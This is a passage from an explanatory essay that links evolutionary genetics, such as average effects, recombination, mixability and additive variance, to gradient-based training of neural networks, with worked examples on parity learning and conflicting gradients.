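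Kucharavy and colleagues started from population genetics instead. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (2023) builds a class of algorithms on the Gillespie–Orr model, in which a population adapts through a succession of beneficial mutations, and shows that these algorithms are equivalent to stochastic gradient descent in certain settings. They used this link to apply ideas from each field to the other. Training often finds flat minima, where small changes to the weights do little harm. This resembles "survival of the flattest" in biology, where high mutation rates lead populations to favour genomes that tolerate mutations over those with the highest fitness.

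*Direct From Darwin*, by the philosopher Daniel Grimmer, finds both results too limited. Engineers usually reduce the step size as training goes on. In the Metropolis model, this would require the temperature or the mutation rate to fall on a schedule, and Grimmer sees no biological reason why either should. Kucharavy's algorithms have a better biological basis, but they treat all directions alike, so they can't take long steps along a narrow ridge and short steps across it.

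### Following one asexual lineage

Grimmer begins with a very large asexual population whose genomes are lists of continuous numbers. In each generation, selection multiplies the share of every genome by its fitness, and mutation then spreads the offspring slightly around their parents. The population as a whole changes without any element of chance. Tracking it exactly is usually impossible, so Grimmer divides it into groups that follow narrow bell curves, and follows one group and its descendants. The mean genome of this lineage changes by

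new mean = old mean + (variance × slope of log fitness) + drift

The variance corresponds to the step size. Suppose a lineage starts with one organism, mutation adds 0.01 to the variance in each generation, and the slope of log fitness is 2. Selection can't move the mean in the first generation because there is no variation yet. It moves the mean by 0.02 in the second generation, 0.04 in the third and 0.06 in the fourth.

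The lineage would soon become too wide for the slope at its centre to describe it. Grimmer therefore narrows it at intervals by picking a smaller group within it at random. This is where the drift comes from, since the chosen group is rarely centred on the old mean. For bell curves, the amount of drift is fixed:

variance of drift = variance added by mutation − change in the lineage's variance

If the lineage has a variance of 0.03 and mutation adds 0.01, the variance rises to 0.04. Bringing it back to 0.03 requires drift with a variance of 0.01, and narrowing it to 0.02 requires drift with a variance of 0.02. If it stays at 0.04, there is no drift. In training, reducing the step size adds noise, and the step size can't grow faster than mutation supplies variation.

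Any such choice of widths correctly describes part of the population, and the widths can differ between directions. Grimmer can therefore derive many advanced training methods as well as plain gradient descent. Adam has to be modified because its momentum can carry a network across flat regions, where an evolving lineage could move only by drift. In the modified version, past slopes can strengthen the effect of the present slope but can't move the network when the present slope is zero.

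This model also handles the objection about correlated noise better. Grimmer lets conditions vary between generations, so one generation of birds might hatch in a desert and the next in a swamp. A mini-batch corresponds to the conditions that a whole generation shares. Selection acts on many organisms under those same conditions, so it pushes *b*₁ and *b*₂ in the same direction by the same amount, though drift adds some independent movement.

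But ordinary training doesn't include the drift that the equivalence requires, so an engineer has to add it before the program counts as a simulation of evolution. The model also assumes that fitness doesn't depend on which other genomes are common, and that the lineage is narrow compared with the curvature of the fitness surface.

### Additive variance without sex

The most important assumption here is that genomes do not recombine. An asexual parent passes on its whole genome apart from new mutations, so a good combination of alleles is as heritable as a good allele. Grimmer describes the genome as acting like a single allele, which removes the distinction between additive and total genetic variance.

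In the earlier A and B population, the average effects of A and B left out the part of AB's advantage that comes from the combination. Without sex, AB, Ab, aB and ab behave like four alleles at one large locus. Each combination's average effect is its own advantage or disadvantage, so the average effects account for all the variance.

Grimmer's model contains selection at two levels. Within a lineage, selection moves the mean genome along the gradient. Between lineages, selection multiplies each lineage's share of the population by its mean fitness every generation, so the fitter lineages gradually replace the others. How much of the selection happens at each level depends on how wide the lineages are. If each lineage had only one organism per generation, its genome would wander at random, and all the selection would be between lineages.

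A single training run corresponds to following one lineage. It includes movement along the gradient but not competition with other lineages, which is where selection among very different whole genomes would occur.

### Good mixers

Sex changes which genomes win. In the example below, two genes have three alleles each, and the last column gives each A allele's mean fitness when the B alleles are equally common:

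| | B1 | B2 | B3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 1.10 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| **A2** | 0.97 | 1.07 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| **A3** | 0.93 | 1.05 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The fittest combination is A1B1. If all nine genotypes start out equally common in an asexual population, A1B1 makes up about 92 percent of it after 100 generations. If recombination keeps the genes independent, A1 usually occurs with a B allele that gives low fitness in combination with it. A2 and B2 have the highest mean fitness across partners, so they take over. The Simons Foundation's *why sex* (2010) shows the same reversal in a computer simulation, where a very fit pair wins without sex and two "good mixers" win with it.

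Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2008) introduced a measure, now called mixability, of how well an allele performs across different combinations of genes. In their simulations, selection with sex reliably favoured alleles that scored well on it. They argue that earlier theory missed this effect because it occurs while the population is still changing. In their account, breaking up good combinations is part of how sex works, because it makes an allele's success depend on more than one lucky set of partner genes. Biologists had usually treated it as a disadvantage of sex.

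Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2012), in *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution*, turned the idea into an equation. They assumed weak selection, meaning that all fitnesses lie between 1 − *s* and 1 + *s* for some very small *s*. An allele's mixability is its mean fitness across partners, weighted by how common each partner is. Measured as a deviation from 1 in units of *s*, it determines the allele's next frequency:

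new frequency = old frequency × (1 + *s* × mixability) ÷ (1 + *s* × average mixability)

If *s* is 0.1 in the table, A2 has a mixability of 0.3, and its frequency rises from 0.333 to 0.341 in one generation. When genes are independent, the difference between two alleles' mean fitnesses is Fisher's average effect of substituting one for the other, so the equation describes selection on average effects.

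Computer scientists call the same rule a multiplicative weights algorithm. A decision maker repeatedly chooses among several options and raises the probability of choosing those that have worked well. Chastain and colleagues describe evolution as a game in which each gene is a player, its alleles are its moves, and all players receive the same payoff, the fitness of the resulting genotype.

But mixability, like any average effect, depends on the population. If 90 percent of the population had B1 and the rest were split equally between B2 and B3, A1 would have a mean fitness of 1.085 and A2 only 0.979. A1 would then be the good mixer, and the sexual population would settle on A1B1 too. Mehta, Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity*, conclude that mixability explains a single step of evolution but not where it ends.

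Chastain and colleagues had found that the game can have a great many equilibria in which several alleles of each gene survive, but Mehta and colleagues showed that these equilibria are usually unstable. In their two-gene model without mutation, selection almost always leaves only one allele of each gene. Each remaining allele then occurs with only one partner, so its effect is no longer averaged over different partners.

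### How independent are the genes?

The equation for mixability assumes that alleles at different loci occur together no more often than they would by chance. Chastain and colleagues justified this assumption with the geneticist Thomas Nagylaki's theorem that a population under weak selection soon comes close to such independence and stays there.

Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, found a gap in the argument. Selection creates associations between genes by multiplying successful combinations, so genes that are exactly independent in one generation generally aren't in the next. Nagylaki's theorem therefore also requires recombination to be fast enough compared with selection. Otherwise, strong associations can build up even when all fitness differences are small.

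Meir and Parkes replaced the approximate rule with an exact one. If selection acts before mating, then for any strength of selection and any rate of recombination,

new frequency = old frequency × mean fitness of the allele's actual carriers ÷ mean fitness of the population

In the earlier population where A and B tend to occur together, this rule correctly gives a rise in A's frequency from 0.5 to 0.533, whereas treating the genes as independent would give only 0.512. The exact rule follows the average excess, not the average effect. Recombination doesn't change this generation's result, but it weakens the association between A and B, which reduces A's misplaced credit in later generations.

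Meir and Parkes also warned that the game doesn't guarantee high fitness. Chastain and colleagues had relied on a standard result that a player using multiplicative weights does nearly as well in the long run as it would have done by sticking to any single move. Meir and Parkes pointed out that any population that settles on a local optimum satisfies this, even a poor one. In simulations with random fitness tables, most populations did not end up with the fittest genotype. Selection for good mixers therefore explains which alleles spread, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting genome is especially fit.

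### When whole genotypes take over

Neher and Shraiman (2009) studied how much recombination it takes to make selection act on alleles. In *Competition between recombination and epistasis can cause a transition*, they simulated haploid populations of 500 to a million organisms, with 25 to 200 varying loci. Each genotype's fitness was the sum of an additive part, from separate alleles, and an epistatic part, from their interactions. In the simpler version of the model, the epistatic part was a random number for each genotype. An organism usually copied itself, but with probability *r* it mated, and the offspring received a random mixture of both parents' genes.

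A fit genotype then grows at a rate of roughly

growth rate = its fitness advantage − *r*

A genome with an advantage of 0.15 and a mating rate of 0.10 multiplies faster than mating breaks it up, so its copies increase by about 5 percent per generation. At a mating rate of 0.40, it disappears quickly despite its advantage. Only its alleles last, and selection acts on each allele according to its average effect across many genetic backgrounds.

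The change from one pattern to the other is abrupt, and it becomes sharper as the number of loci grows. Below a critical rate of mating, the population becomes a set of competing clones, with strong associations between alleles throughout the genome, while above that rate the loci are nearly independent. The critical rate is proportional to the strength of the interactions and rises slowly with population size, because a larger population produces more exceptional combinations. Many individually weak interactions can add up to an advantage large enough to keep a genotype intact.

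Selection on alleles is slower than selection on whole genotypes, because with 100 loci of similar effect, a typical allele's effect is only about a tenth of the typical additive difference between organisms. It also doesn't act on the epistatic part of fitness, so the population may end up with a worse genotype. But a population that never mates can't end up with anything better than the best genotype it started with, since the model has no new mutations. In large populations, the final genotype was fittest when the mating rate was just below the critical value. At that rate, mating still produced new combinations, and the best ones could multiply before mating broke them up.

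Neher and Shraiman also found an intermediate pattern. On real chromosomes, recombination seldom separates genes that lie close together. When interacting genes formed clusters, blocks of cooperating alleles stayed together while recombination reshuffled the blocks. Selection among alleles and selection among whole genomes are therefore the two ends of a range, and a species can lie between them.

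### One network and no recombination

An ordinary training run has no recombination, which puts it at the whole-genome end of this range. But it has only one network, so it lacks the competing clones that selection among whole genomes requires. The closest biological counterpart is the series of changes within a single asexual lineage.

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* argues that adaptation doesn't require a population. It compares a network in training with Pando, an aspen grove of about 40 hectares that grows from one root system. Trees in good places last longer than trees in bad ones, and new trees grow near old ones, so the grove gradually improves its shape without reproducing. Similarly, weights close to their best values have small slopes and tend to stay where they are.

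The comparison is useful, but it plays down an important difference. Pando sends up shoots in good and bad places alike, and those in bad places die, whereas gradient descent calculates which way to move before it moves. A mini-batch makes that direction somewhat random, but it doesn't supply alternatives from which the worse ones are removed. The mutation model and Grimmer's lineages reach the same average direction as gradient descent by producing variation and then selecting from it.

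In one respect, a gradient step resembles selection on alleles, because it gives every weight a separate score and adds up the effects. In the two-weight network with both weights at 0.5, a step size of 0.1 raises each weight by 0.0375. The predicted fall in loss, from the two slopes together, is 0.0281, and the actual fall is 0.0284. Interaction and curvature account for the difference, much as epistasis and dominance account for what Fisher's average effects leave out.

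The backgrounds behind those scores differ. In a sexual population of two-weight networks, *w*₁ would have to do well with every common value of *w*₂, but in an ordinary training run the two weights only have to fit each other. The result is closer to A1B1 than to a pair of alleles that each do well with many partners.

For this reason, findings about sexual populations transfer poorly to ordinary training. Recombination penalizes an allele that works only with rare combinations of other alleles, but gradient descent has no such penalty unless an engineer adds one, for example by using dropout. A weight can therefore work very well in the network it was trained in but be useless or harmful in another network that performs equally well.

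## When does averaging leave nothing to select?

An allele that helps in half of its backgrounds and does equal harm in the other half has an average effect of zero. Selection on single alleles then has nothing to act on, even if the right combination would raise fitness considerably. Training can stall in a similar way when the correct output depends on a combination of inputs and no single input is informative.

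### Matching pairs

Suppose a haploid species has two loci, and organisms are fitter when their alleles match:

| | with B | with b |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| **a** | 1.0 | 1.1 |

Substituting A for a adds 0.1 to fitness in an organism with B and subtracts 0.1 in an organism with b. If the loci are independent and B has frequency *q*, the average effect of A is

0.1 × *q* − 0.1 × (1 − *q*) = 0.2*q* − 0.1

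When *q* is 0.5, A's average effect is zero. If A also has a frequency of 0.5, B's average effect is zero too. Fitness still varies, since half the organisms have a fitness of 1.1 and half have 1.0, but none of this variance is additive. If B's frequency rises to 0.6, A's average effect becomes +0.02, and if it falls to 0.4, the effect becomes −0.02. The interaction is present at all three frequencies, but its effects cancel in the average when the background is evenly balanced.

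Without sex, the matching genotypes leave more offspring than the others, and mean fitness climbs from 1.05 toward 1.1 while both allele frequencies stay at one half. With free recombination, mating keeps breaking up the matching pairs, and mean fitness stops rising at about 1.052.

This stalemate doesn't last in a finite population, because chance moves the frequencies. Suppose A and B both drift up to 0.51. Each now has a slightly positive average effect, which grows as the other allele spreads. Their distance from one half grows by about 5 percent per generation at first, and after roughly 120 generations both have reached 99 percent. If both had drifted down instead, the population would have ended up with ab.

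### Parity

The matching pairs are the smallest case of a problem that computer scientists have studied for decades. Write +1 for A and B, and −1 for a and b. Fitness is then

fitness = 1.05 + 0.05 × (first allele) × (second allele)

Computer scientists call such a product a parity function. In a parity problem, each input is a string of bits that are on (+1) or off (−1), and the answer is the product of the bits in a hidden subset. The answer is +1 if an even number of those bits are off, and −1 otherwise. The learner receives random inputs with their answers and has to find the subset.

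Suppose the subset contains bits 1, 3 and 4. Flipping any one of them always flips the answer. Yet knowing bit 1 alone doesn't help predict the answer, because bits 3 and 4 are as likely to reverse its effect as to preserve it. Knowing only bits 1 and 3 doesn't help either. The inputs interact here, not the weights, but training can only adjust the weights according to what the inputs reveal.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks to compute the parity of a randomly chosen subset of their input bits. The networks had one hidden layer with ten units per input bit, which is more than enough to represent any parity function. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as the number of input bits grew, and at about 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing.

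The explanation starts from the slope for a single weight. With a squared-error loss, the slope is the average over inputs of

(output − answer) × *s*

where *s* is the rate at which the output rises with that weight. The hidden subset affects only the average of answer × *s*, which measures how well *s* correlates with the answer. There are 2*ᵈ* possible subsets of *d* bits, and the parity functions for any two of them are uncorrelated. It follows that the squared correlations of *s* with all 2*ᵈ* functions add up to the mean square of *s*. A typical one is therefore only 1/2*ᵈ* of that total.

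With 30 bits, there are about a billion subsets, so the typical signal is about 1/33,000 the size of *s*. The rest of the slope is the same whichever subset is correct. A mini-batch would need around a billion examples for such a signal to stand out from the sampling noise. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved a bound of this kind for any architecture, so a deeper or wider network would not solve the problem.

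Parity is easy for a method that doesn't average. Each example gives one equation about which bits belong to the subset, and a few more than 30 examples are usually enough to solve for all 30 bits by Gaussian elimination. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) notes that the individual gradients on a list of random inputs can also contain enough information to reconstruct the subset. The 2017 theorem therefore didn't prove that stochastic gradient descent can't learn parity. Researchers later built a network that does learn parity by stochastic gradient descent, but only by designing it so that training carries out Gaussian elimination.

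### What selection can evolve

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant used parity to show a limit of natural selection. His paper *Evolvability* (2006) models a circuit in a cell that has to respond to *n* conditions, each present or absent. Each combination of conditions has an ideal response. An organism gains 1 when its circuit gives this response and loses 1 when it doesn't, and the circuit's performance is the average of these scores.

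In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants, and the population tests each one in a limited number of situations. Both numbers may grow like *n*² or another fixed power of *n*, but not exponentially. If some variants do measurably better than the current circuit, selection adopts one of them. Otherwise, it adopts one that does about equally well. A class of ideal functions is evolvable if this process reaches nearly perfect performance from any starting point in a similarly limited number of generations.

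For some useful functions, averaging does leave differences that selection can act on. Suppose the ideal circuit responds only when conditions 1, 2 and 3 are all present, and every combination of conditions is equally common. A circuit that always responds is wrong 7/8 of the time. A mutation that makes it respond only when condition 4 is present reduces its error rate to 1/2, even though condition 4 is irrelevant. Later mutations can add the right conditions and remove the wrong one, and each useful change improves performance measurably. Valiant proved that selection can evolve any rule of this type when all combinations are equally common.

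Averaging can leave nothing to select when the ideal function is a parity function. If the ideal function is the parity of 15 conditions, a circuit that computes the parity of 14 of them has a performance of zero, the same as a circuit that responds at random. Selection therefore can't favor the first circuit over the second, even though the first is almost right. Parity may seem an unnatural thing for a cell to compute, and Valiant (2009) argued that the theory predicts this, since evolution can't rely on mechanisms that it can't produce.

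This selection differs from selection on alleles because it compares whole circuits and averages over conditions. The important restriction is that selection responds only to a variant's total score, not to how it did in each situation. Learning theorists had already studied a similar restriction, in which a learner uses statistical queries. The learner can request only averages over examples, such as how often the answer is +1 when bit 3 is on, and it receives each average with a small error. Valiant showed that anything evolvable is also learnable from such queries, and theorists had already proved that parity is not learnable this way.

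As *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) recounts, Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that evolvability is equivalent to learnability from correlational queries, which return only the average of the answer multiplied by some function of the input. With a squared-error loss, the gradient depends on the answers only through the average of answer × *s*. Selection in Valiant's model and training with precisely averaged gradients therefore use the same kind of information, and neither can learn parity.

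The equivalence concerns what is possible with well-chosen mutations and queries, so it doesn't imply that a particular species or network will learn everything that is learnable in principle. It also applies less directly to ordinary training, which uses small samples. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) calls the link between query limits and the difficulty of actual training only a heuristic. In one of its examples, the query limits predict that the number of samples must grow as a power of the number of inputs, but stochastic gradient descent needs only a number proportional to the logarithm of the number of inputs. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) addresses a difficulty that query limits can't explain, which is that networks have trouble learning even one parity function that stays the same in every run. Query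 limits apply only to large families of targets, because a learner that already knows the target needs no queries.

### Small signals that add up

A random subset of 30 bits contains about 15 of them. Smaller subsets are easier to find, and *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) showed that ordinary training can find them. The researchers trained 15 kinds of network on inputs of 10, 20 or 30 bits, with hidden subsets of two, three or four. With a suitable step size, at least a fifth of the runs succeeded within 100,000 steps for every combination of settings. The hardest case, four bits out of 30, had 27,405 possible subsets.

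In most of these runs, accuracy stayed near 50 percent for a long time and then rose abruptly to 100 percent. Two results suggest that this was not a random search that eventually got lucky. Some random searches would succeed very early, but Barak and colleagues saw no run do so in a million. The time to success also depended mainly on the initial weights, and much less on which examples the program drew.

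They attribute this to the network's own units, which unbalance the background. For example, a network might have five input bits, of which the first two form the hidden subset, and a single hidden unit with all its weights set to 1. The unit is active only if most of the bits are on, so only the 16 inputs that activate it contribute to the gradient. The second bit is on in 11 of these 16 inputs, or 69 percent, so the first bit correlates with the answer among them. This is the same effect as B rising from 0.5 to 0.6.

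If training rewards the unit for agreeing with the answer, the slopes of the loss are −0.1875 for the first two weights and +0.0625 for the other three. Gradient descent raises the relevant weights and lowers the irrelevant ones. In larger problems the difference is much smaller. For *n* bits and a subset of *k*, its size is proportional to

1 ÷ *n*^((*k* − 1)/2)

and finding it takes a number of examples roughly proportional to *n*^(*k* − 1). Each step moves the relevant weights slightly in the right direction, and this progress eventually shows up in the accuracy. For an idealized network, Barak and colleagues proved that the error stays at 49 percent or more for nearly all the time before success.

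This evidence is strong for small problems. For larger ones, the number of steps grew faster than the small cases had suggested, and the proof for standard networks requires enormous mini-batches. A flat stretch of the loss can also be impossible to cross in practice even when a downhill path exists. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies networks with a tree structure for which the parity of all *n* bits creates no false minima of the kind that traps training. From some starting points, however, every downhill path has an order of at least *n*/2, which means that the loss at first falls no faster than the distance travelled raised to the power *n*/2. With 30 bits, a move of 0.1 would reduce the loss by something like 0.1¹⁵, which is far too little to guide a search.

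### Easier parts first

Interactions are much easier to learn when simpler effects lead up to them. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, compared two targets that depend on the same three bits out of *d*:

first target = *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃

second target = *z*₁ + *z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃

The first target is a pure parity function. The second contains the same three-way interaction, but its first term correlates with a single bit. Training soon picks up *z*₁, after which some units are active mainly when *z*₁ is on. Among those inputs, *z*₁*z*₂ equals *z*₂, so the second bit gains a signal, and later the third does too. Abbe and colleagues showed that a number of examples proportional to *d* is enough for the second target but not for the first. More generally, that many examples are enough only if the target's terms can be ordered so that each adds at most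 one new bit. The condition is also sufficient except in rare, finely balanced cases.

The matching pairs can have a staircase too, if one allele has an advantage of its own. Suppose A adds 0.02 to fitness whatever the other allele is, and A and B both start at a frequency of one half. A's average effect is then 0.02 and B's is zero. As A spreads, its interaction with B gives B a positive average effect, which is +0.001 after one generation, when A has risen to about 0.505, and +0.02 by the time A reaches 0.6.

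Some targets require several new bits at once, and Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, called the largest such jump the target's leap. They conjectured that training on fresh examples takes a number of steps roughly proportional to

*d*^(leap − 1), or to *d* if the leap is 1

They tested a target with 100 inputs and four terms, which involved the first 1, 5, 9 and 14 relevant bits. The network learned the first bit in roughly *d* steps, the next two groups of four in roughly *d*³ steps each, and the last group of five in roughly *d*⁴ steps. With *d* = 100, these are on the order of a hundred, a million and a hundred million steps. By the same formula, a parity function of all 14 bits without the simpler terms would take about 10²⁶ steps.

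The general formula remains a conjecture. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for two-layer networks under technical assumptions, and *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) still describes the lower limit as proved only in specific settings. The conjecture assumes that the network sees each example once, the inputs are random and independent, and the loss is squared error. Later researchers avoided the limit by changing these conditions.

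### Ways around the average

The simplest change is to use the same examples twice. The first step on an example moves the weights by an amount that depends on its answer, *y*. In the second step, the program multiplies *y* by a slope that already depends on *y*, so the update now contains *y*² as well. This can reveal bits that *y* alone conceals. Suppose that

*y* = *z*₁*z*₂ + *z*₁*z*₂*z*₃ = *z*₁*z*₂ × (1 + *z*₃)

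No single bit correlates with *y*. But *y* is zero when the third bit, *z*₃, is off, and 2 or −2 when it is on, so *y*² correlates perfectly with *z*₃.

*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) proved that two steps on the same batch are enough to learn a large class of targets, including some that a single pass over the data can't learn efficiently. *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) found a similar benefit from processing each example twice in a row, and noted that it also appears when ordinary training makes several passes over the data.

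These results overturned a 2023 conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that, even with reuse, the number of examples would have to grow as *d*^(leap/2). For a leap of 6 and 100 inputs, that is about a million examples. Later work found that a number proportional to *d* × log *d* is enough for polynomial targets that depend on one direction in the input. Some other loss functions have the same effect without reuse. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) adds that the step size changes what information training can extract.

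Squaring the answer doesn't help with pure parity, since *y* is always +1 or −1 and its square is 1. Reusing examples can still reduce the number needed. Barak and colleagues trained networks repeatedly on small fixed samples, and some first memorized the sample and only much later, suddenly, learned the rule. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

Changing the inputs helps with parity. Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025), in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, gave each input bit its own random bias, so one might be on 60 percent of the time and another 45 percent. They proved that with high probability every relevant bit then correlates with the answer, and that a two-layer network can learn any function of a small, fixed number of bits from roughly *d*² examples. In their experiments, the long plateaus in training got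 shorter as the biases grew.

Biasing the inputs is like shifting B's frequency, but it helps less when more inputs interact. In the matching pairs, a frequency of 0.6 gives B an average value of 0.2, so A's effect is 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02. If fitness depended on the product of four alleles instead of two, and the other three had frequencies of 0.6, A's effect would be 0.1 × 0.2³, or 0.0008. Such biases are useful for small subsets of bits, but not for the 15 or so that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues typically chose.

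A third approach keeps the inputs evenly balanced but changes their order. In *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations*, Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2026) let each input differ from the one before it by at most one randomly chosen bit. If the answer changes, that bit must be relevant. A program could keep a list of such bits, but they wanted to know whether gradient training would find them unaided. It did when the loss compared changes in the network's output with changes in the answer. With this loss, the number of examples needed was roughly proportional to *d* for subsets of any fixed size.

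The matching pairs show why this works. Substituting A changes fitness by +0.1 in half the organisms and by −0.1 in the other half. The average of these changes is zero, but the average of their squares is 0.01. For an irrelevant allele, both averages would be zero. Comparing inputs that differ in one bit, like comparing organisms that differ in one allele, lets the learner measure the size of an effect before effects of opposite sign cancel. Cornacchia and colleagues proved that the order of the inputs alone helps little when training uses large batches and standard losses, although their experiments suggest that it sometimes helps with small batches.

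### A needle in a haystack

Populations can also avoid relying on the average, because they contain whole genotypes as well as alleles. Hinton and Nowlan simulated organisms that had to match a 20-digit target exactly, and concluded that a sexual population could not solve this problem unless its members learned during their lives.

Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014) showed in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* that this was wrong. In the simulation, the correct genotype has a fitness of 20 and all others have a fitness of 1. If each correct allele has a frequency of one half and the loci are independent, its average effect is 19/2¹⁹, or about 0.00004. Unlike the average effect in a balanced parity problem, this isn't zero.

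Selection doesn't have to rely on this average, because the correct genotype multiplies as soon as it exists, and its alleles then occur together far more often than they would by chance. An earlier analysis left out these associations and predicted that a population starting with each correct allele at a frequency of one quarter would need 520 million generations. Santos and colleagues calculated that an infinite asexual population would need only 15.

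But an infinite population contains the correct genotype from the start, so this calculation leaves out the search for it. Their simulations of 1,000 sexual organisms are a better test. The correct genotype took over within 150 generations in 14 of 100 runs. In most of the others, wrong alleles could spread by chance before the right combination appeared.

Success also depended on limited recombination. Chromosomes exchanged a single segment at each mating, so an offspring of the correct genotype and a random partner had about a 1 in 19 chance of being correct too. With 20 offspring, the expected number of correct ones was slightly more than 1. If mating had shuffled all 20 loci independently, the expected number would have been only 0.06, and the genotype would have been lost almost as soon as it appeared. Neher and Shraiman found the same competition between selection and mating.

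### Why so much genetic variance is additive

Geneticists usually find a lot of additive variance, even though interactions between genes can leave none. In *Data and Theory Point to Mainly Additive Genetic Variance for Complex Traits*, Hill, Goddard and Visscher (2008) reviewed studies of many traits and species and found that additive variance typically made up more than half of the genetic variance, and often close to all of it. Yet biologists know that genes work together in pathways and networks.

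Hill and colleagues resolved the paradox with the distribution of allele frequencies. The matching pairs illustrate the argument, because the additive share of the variance depends heavily on how common the alleles are:

| Frequency of A and of B | Average effect of each | Additive share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.02 | 8% |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 78% |
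| 0.99 | 0.098 | 98% |

Additive variance makes up a large share of the total when each locus has one common allele and one rare one, as most variable loci in natural populations do. If all allele frequencies were equally likely, the share would be half for loci like these. Under the U-shaped distribution that population genetics predicts without selection, cut off at 1 and 99 percent, it would be about 73 percent.

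Geneticists distinguish biological epistasis, in which gene variants interact inside the organism, from statistical epistasis, the part of the variation in a population that an additive model (a sum of separate effects) can't capture. *Open problems in human trait genetics* describes the common view that biological epistasis is widespread but statistical epistasis is small. It cites an analysis of nearly all the twin studies published between 1958 and 2012 as strong evidence for the additive model, but warns that researchers now often take the model for granted.

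Interactions account for more of the variance in some populations. *Dominance is common in mammals and is associated with trans-acting gene expression* analysed 584 traits in crossbred pigs and in rats and mice from mixed laboratory stocks. Dominance accounted for an average of about a quarter of the genetic variance in the 425 traits with appreciable dominance variance, a figure that excludes the traits with little or none. Crossbreeding also tends to bring alleles to intermediate frequencies, where interactions should be easier to see according to Hill and colleagues' argument.

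Selection also uses up additive variance, so the remaining variation may have little average effect. *The Origin of Additive Genetic Variance Driven by Positive Selection* notes that heritability tends to be lower for traits closely tied to fitness. In wild female red deer, researchers estimated a heritability of zero for lifespan and total number of offspring, but much higher values for leg and jaw length. This fits the prediction, but it doesn't show that hidden interactions remain in the deer, because the variation in lifespan could be almost entirely environmental.

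A large additive share doesn't show that genes act independently either, partly because the standard analysis fits the alleles' separate effects first and assigns only the remaining variance to interactions. For the matching pairs, an analyst who started instead with a single variable for whether the alleles match would account for all of the variance and leave nothing for additive effects.

Huang and Mackay made this argument in general form in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis* (2016). They showed that models built mainly on non-additive terms can also capture most of the genetic variation, so the relative sizes of the variance components don't show how genes act. Additive variance is still useful in practice, because a breeder who wants to predict the next generation needs to know the average effects in the present population,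 whatever mechanism produces them.

### Interactions and long-term selection

As allele frequencies change over many generations, hidden gene interactions can become visible. In *The effect of gene interactions on the long-term response to selection* (2016), Paixão and Barton asked how much selection can raise a trait in total without new mutations. They found that this limit depends on whether chance or selection has more influence on each allele's frequency.

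If drift dominates selection, the total response of a haploid population to selection is proportional to its initial genetic variance, including the part due to interactions. A population of matching pairs with all frequencies at one half has no additive variance at first, but it can still respond, because drift moves the frequencies away from one half and so turns some of the interaction variance into additive variance.

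If selection dominates, interactions increase the total response only when some alleles that are harmful at first become beneficial as the genetic background changes. In an earlier example, allele A began to spread only once B was common enough. In this case, the initial variance components don't determine how far selection can go. To predict that limit, a biologist would need to know how genotypes produce the trait, including combinations that are still rare.

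## What happens when inputs pull a parameter in opposite directions?

An allele's effect can depend on the environment as well as on other genes. Suppose an allele gives a plant shallower roots, which adds 0.1 to fitness on wet ground and subtracts 0.3 on dry ground. If 80 percent of the plants grow on wet ground, the average effect is

0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = +0.02

The allele spreads even though it seriously harms a fifth of its carriers. If only 70 percent of the ground were wet, the average effect would be −0.02 and the allele would decline.

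In training, inputs play the role that environments play for a gene. Raising a weight can lower the loss on some inputs and raise it on others, even if every other weight stays fixed. Plants on wet and dry ground can evolve genetic differences if they rarely interbreed, but a network uses the same weights for every input, so it can't keep a separate value of a weight for each group of inputs.

### Ninety inputs against ten

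Suppose the slope of the loss for some weight is −1 on 90 inputs and +8 on 10 others. The average slope is

(90 × (−1) + 10 × 8) ÷ 100 = −0.1

With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent raises the weight by 0.01. The loss falls by about 0.01 on each of the 90 inputs and rises by about 0.08, eight times as much, on each of the other 10. The average loss therefore falls by only about 0.001.

A small change in the mix of inputs can also reverse the direction of the step. If the minority made up 12 percent of the inputs instead of 10, the average slope would be +0.08 and gradient descent would lower the weight. The minority's share varies by more than that across mini-batches. A mini-batch of 64 inputs pushes the weight down if eight or more come from the minority, which happens in about 31 percent of random mini-batches.

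The long-run result depends on whether the network can distinguish the two kinds of input. Suppose another weight, *v*, adds to the first weight on minority inputs and has no effect on the rest. The slope for *v* is +8 on the 10 minority inputs and zero on the others, so its average is +0.8. The same training step raises the first weight by 0.01 and lowers *v* by 0.08. On minority inputs, the sum of the two weights falls by 0.07, so the loss decreases for both kinds of input. Genes that switch on only under certain conditions give organisms a similar way to resolve such conflicts.

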